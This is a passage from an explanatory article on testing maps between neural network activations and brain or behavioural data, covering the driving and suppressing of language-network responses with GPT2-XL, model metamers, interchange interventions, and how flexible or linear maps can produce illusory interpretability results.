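2. The researchers fitted a ridge regression from GPT2-XL's activations to the average response of the left-hemisphere language network. On held-out sentences, its predictions correlated at 0.38 with the responses, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.
3. They used the regression to predict responses to about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts, then picked 250 that should produce the strongest responses and 250 that should produce the weakest.
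4. New participants read these sentences along with the original ones.

The researchers chose sentences such as "Turin loves me not, nor will" to drive activity up and sentences such as "We were sitting on the couch" to suppress it. They also tried editing random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. The table shows the results relative to the responses to the original sentences.

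| Experiment | New participants | Drive sentences | Suppress sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentences, mixed together | 3 | +85.7% | −97.5% |
| Chosen sentences, grouped by type | 4 | +12.9% | −56.6% |
| Edited sentences | 2 | +57% | No suppression |

The edited sentences often resembled lists of words, which the regression had never been fitted to. Tuckute and colleagues think this is the most likely reason the sentences did not suppress activity.

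These results are strong evidence that the map predicts something real about brain responses to language. Slow drift in the recordings, which inflated many earlier brain scores, can't explain why its predictions held for new sentences in new people. Neither can sentence length, because the map was trained only on six-word sentences. For the 1,000 original sentences, its predictions still correlated at 0.30 with the new participants' responses, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.39.

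But successful control doesn't show that GPT2-XL and the brain process sentences in the same way. The target was a single number, the average activity of the whole network, and models that work quite differently could predict it. An encoding model based on BERT-large, which reads sentences in both directions, also predicted held-out responses well.

A simpler property might also have been enough to find such sentences. More surprising sentences produced stronger responses, with a correlation of 0.30 between surprisal and activity. Encoding models that used only surprisal predicted activity much less well than GPT2-XL did, so surprisal isn't the whole explanation. But people's ratings of how common a sentence is correlated at −0.41 with activity averaged over ten participants. Choosing sentences that people rate as very common or very rare would be a useful comparison.

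Changing a sentence changes its grammar, meaning, familiarity and emotional tone together, so it doesn't isolate one direction as editing activations can. The experiment also doesn't test whether GPT2-XL uses the direction that predicts brain activity, because the researchers didn't alter the model's activations.

### Controversial stimuli and model metamers

Researchers can also use controversial stimuli, on which models disagree, to help decide between the models. People's answers to such a stimulus can count against at least one of them. In the greenness and animacy example, Models 1 and 2 disagree about the leaf, the lizard and the dog.

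*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* used this approach to compare nine language models. The researchers searched for pairs of sentences where one model assigned a higher probability to the first sentence and another model to the second, then asked people which sentence was more likely. GPT-2 matched people's judgments best overall, but these pairs also revealed clear failures in GPT-2.

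The researcher has to fix the map before searching for controversial stimuli. If the researcher can reweight every feature for each comparison, Models 1 and 2 no longer make any different predictions. With fixed maps, people's answers can be evidence against a particular combination of network and map, but either the network or the map may be wrong.

Model metamers work the other way round. They are stimuli that a model treats as equal although they may look or sound completely different to people. The name comes from colour science, where two physically different lights can look exactly the same. To make a metamer of a photograph x, a researcher starts with noise and adjusts the pixels of a new image x′ to minimise

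‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where f gives the activations at the chosen layer. If the network ignores only the differences that people ignore, people should recognise the same object in both images.

In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues reported that metamers made from the late layers of vision and hearing networks were often completely unrecognisable to people. Changing the networks made their metamers more recognisable, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did. Other networks often failed to recognise the same metamers, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that other networks don't. Networks with higher brain scores didn't reliably produce more recognisable metamers, so a good fit on natural images doesn't rule out this mismatch with human perception.

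The same method could test a representation map W by minimising ‖Wf(x′) − Wf(x)‖² instead. If W produces 49 human latents, images x and x′ will have the same 49 values but may differ in many other ways. If those latents determine people's odd-one-out choices, replacing x with x′ in a triplet shouldn't change which object they pick. The map can pass this test even if people can tell the two images apart.

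### Interchange interventions

The tests so far use a map already fitted to human data. Interpretability researchers often train the map on the intervention itself instead. They propose an algorithm that the network might be using, then look for a map under which changing part of the network's activity has the same effect as changing a step of the algorithm. In psychology, the algorithm could be a theory of how people perform the task.

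For example, a language model has to complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". One possible algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then answers with the other name. An interchange intervention tests this with a second sentence in which the giver is the first person mentioned:

1. Run the network on both sentences and record the activations at one layer.
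2. Apply an invertible map φ to both sets of activations, and assign some of the resulting coordinates to "first or second".
3. Replace those coordinates for the Juana sentence with the ones from the second sentence.
4. Convert the result back into activations with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.

The algorithm would now treat Juana as the giver and answer "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. A common method, distributed alignment search, adjusts φ to maximize this accuracy, usually restricting φ to rotations.

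### Why an unrestricted map can always succeed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, some φ will match a network perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
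- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. An unrestricted φ⁻¹ can send this combination to any unused activations. By the third assumption, some activations lead to the answer that the algorithm requires, so φ⁻¹ can send the combination to those. The network then gives the right answer after every swap, but only because the map itself computes what the algorithm requires.

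The second and third assumptions may fail in some networks, and a perfect map might be impossible to learn from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of different complexity. In one task, a small network received two pairs of number lists and had to decide whether both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, two of the three proposed algorithms fit the earlier layers much better than the third layer. With a flexible nonlinear map, this difference disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. The flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

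The researchers then tested the two-name task on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task, but flexible maps matched the algorithm to models of every size. Accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can already solve the task. An untrained network preserves information about the names and their order, and the map can learn the rest of the computation.

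Accuracy was low when the fitting and test sentences contained different names, so the map had learned something about particular names instead of a general rule. The matching task also included a third algorithm that copied the first list of numbers, and for this one accuracy stayed around 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm, so a perfect map can exist but be hard to find.

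Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs is sensible, but its flexibility still needs to be limited. The flexible maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained networks. How well a map generalises also depends on how different the researcher makes the test inputs from those used to fit the map.

### Linear maps can also mislead

Another response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally justify that intuition.

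The restriction could also hide real nonlinear representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. It also discusses a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first found a nonlinear representation of the board, but Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one by asking whether each piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. A linear map may therefore fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong variable.

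Linear maps can still produce a false success. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no effect on later layers. In this simplified version, g is the value of that unit, and n is the value along a direction that controls the verb's number, with negative values making it singular and positive values making it plural. The map is p = g and q = n − g, and the intervention swaps only p.

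| | g | n | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "The woman" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| "The man" with p from "the woman" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Converting back gives n = p + q = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The model doesn't use the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", but the intervention makes it seem as if it does. The map has linked a direction that controls the output with a unit that carries information but doesn't affect the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

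The same false connection appeared in a real one-billion-parameter Pythia model. A more worrying case involved two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where the proposed variable was plausible. An algorithm adding 27 and 64 would carry a one into the tens column, so replacing that carry with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates could.

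Removing those two dimensions hardly affected ordinary addition. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs. The dimensions could control the answer but apparently weren't necessary for addition. This isn't conclusive, since language models can sometimes compensate for missing components.

Researchers disagree about when such a result is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues objected to interventions that use directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along those directions. Sutter and colleagues later objected instead to connecting two directions that the model uses independently, but they don't fully define independence, and their examples rely partly on judgements about what a competent model should do.

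Intervening on a direction mapped to human latents supports the claim that the model uses that direction only if the researcher restricts the map class in advance. The restriction needs a justification that doesn't depend on the intervention's success. For example, differences between individual brains could justify an inter-animal transform class. The researcher can then fit the map to human data and freeze it before intervening, so that the map can't learn to produce the desired output. Removing the direction should also impair the behaviour it supposedly supports. If researchers train the map on interventions, they should repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. High accuracy there would show that the map can succeed without anything the network has learned.
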